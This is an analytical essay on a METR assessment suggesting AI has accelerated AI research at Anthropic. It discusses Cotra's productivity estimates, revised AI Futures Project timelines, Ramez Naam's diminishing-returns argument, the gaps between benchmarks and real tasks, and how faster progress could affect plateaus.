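If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence. The estimate has three steps:

1. AI capabilities grow through better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms supply half to two-thirds of normal growth and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 times, because METR's figures are uncertain.
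2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as their own labour. If the two matter equally and combine as a geometric mean, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive, the square of the previous range.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep becoming more productive just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra's guess is about tenfold.

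Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, which is surprisingly close. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. METR (2026) has since found signs that newer tools speed programmers up, but its old trial method no longer works reliably. In a separate review, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

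The second step also depends on how strong the bottlenecks are. With the harmonic mean that Benjamin Jones prefers, and no extra computing for experiments, even infinitely productive researchers could at most double the pace of algorithmic progress. If algorithms are improving 2.5 times as fast, bottlenecks in AI research must be weaker than the harmonic mean implies, or AI must be helping researchers get more from each experiment. But METR's estimate may be too high.

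### Will the acceleration compound?

If better AI speeds up AI research, it will help produce even better AI, and the acceleration could grow. Cotra argues that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, changed its forecasts sharply because of METR's estimate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that an AI that could replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecaster's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026.

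In one method, they run their existing model many times with different assumptions about research and keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. In the median of these runs, the AI researcher arrives in February 2027. If they also require a factor of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date is later. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

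Rough arithmetic shows why such forecasts can change so much. If AI added 20% to the pace in May and 70% in November, its contribution grew 3.5-fold in six months. Another six months of the same growth would raise that contribution to 245%, making the pace about 3.5 times normal. But if AI added only 40% in November, the same calculation gives a pace of 1.8 times normal. A modest error in METR's estimate would change the forecast a great deal. The new forecasts also rely on that estimate, so they can't count as independent support for it.

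#### Naam's case for diminishing returns

The technology writer Ramez Naam expects rapid progress but doubts that it will keep accelerating on its own. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would sustain itself only if it were 5 to 10 times as strong.

If each point of improvement in AI produced only 0.1 to 0.2 further points through faster research, an initial gain of 10 points would lead to another 1 to 2, then 0.1 to 0.4, and so on, for a total of only about 11 to 12.5 points. If each point instead produced at least one more, the gains would never die out.

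Naam made this estimate before METR published its assessment, which suggests stronger feedback. Naam and Cotra agree that ideas get harder to find and that keeping up the pace takes ever more research effort, but they disagree about whether AI will improve quickly enough to supply that effort.

In November, Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared test-based forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete with the length of real tasks it completes at OpenAI and Google with 80% success. For the same models, the forecast lengths are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best models on 1 September, extrapolating from test scores gives 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's internal estimate is about 12 minutes and Google's is about 9.

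Much of this gap may come from how messy real work is. Some real tasks may also be impossible for any model, perhaps because nobody has written down the necessary information. If one task in ten is impossible, a model has to complete 89% of the rest to succeed at 80% overall. An 80% success rate is hard to reach even on METR's own tests, where Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is about 12 hours at 50% success but 70 minutes at 80%.

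A large gap between tests and real work also doesn't show that progress is slow. If real tasks were always 100 times shorter than forecast but lengthened at the same rate, the acceleration would be the same. Naam's more important finding is that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October, because real tasks lengthened much more slowly than the forecasts implied. That counts against the forecasts, and somewhat against the idea that better test scores quickly lead to faster research. It counts less against METR's estimate, which covers well-specified tasks at a different company. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less than OpenAI and could be further ahead.

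The growth of reinforcement learning may also have given AI a boost that companies can't repeat. A company that raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50% gives it 50 times as much compute without buying more computers. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total compute. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027. METR's assessment shows no such slowdown at Anthropic up to October 2026.

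### What other fields can expect

Even if AI has made AI research 1.7 times as fast, it would probably speed up a field with slow physical experiments by less. A 1.7-fold speedup would cut a 20-year wait to about 12 years, but only to about 16 if AI couldn't shorten half of that wait.

AI researchers can also give their models tasks with clear goals and automatic scores, which chemists and drug researchers often can't do. Anthropic's staff can use the company's best models before anyone else, and they have far more computing power than most laboratories could afford.

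Other fields will still benefit indirectly if AI improves faster, because they will get better tools sooner, though they will still need physical tests.

### Why faster progress may not shorten a plateau

Anthropic was not on a plateau before October 2025. Its index was rising by 15 points a year, and its earlier models were already useful. METR's assessment therefore tests whether AI can speed up a field that is already advancing, which is easier than restarting one that has stopped.

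Faster progress on a training method can lengthen the plateau that follows. Suppose the current method will reach its ceiling in 10 years and its successor will be ready in 12. The plateau will last two years. If AI doubles the speed of work on the current method alone, it will reach its ceiling in five years and the plateau will last seven. If AI also halves the time needed to develop the successor, the plateau will last only one year. The longer plateau is more likely if researchers concentrate on the current method and neglect the alternatives.

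Whether AI can find the next method therefore matters more for plateaus than how quickly it improves the current one. So far there is little public evidence that it can. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI working without human help could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. However, researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting such contributions could come soon. When reinforcement learning levels off, it may provide a clearer test, because AI will be able to help look for a successor method from the start.
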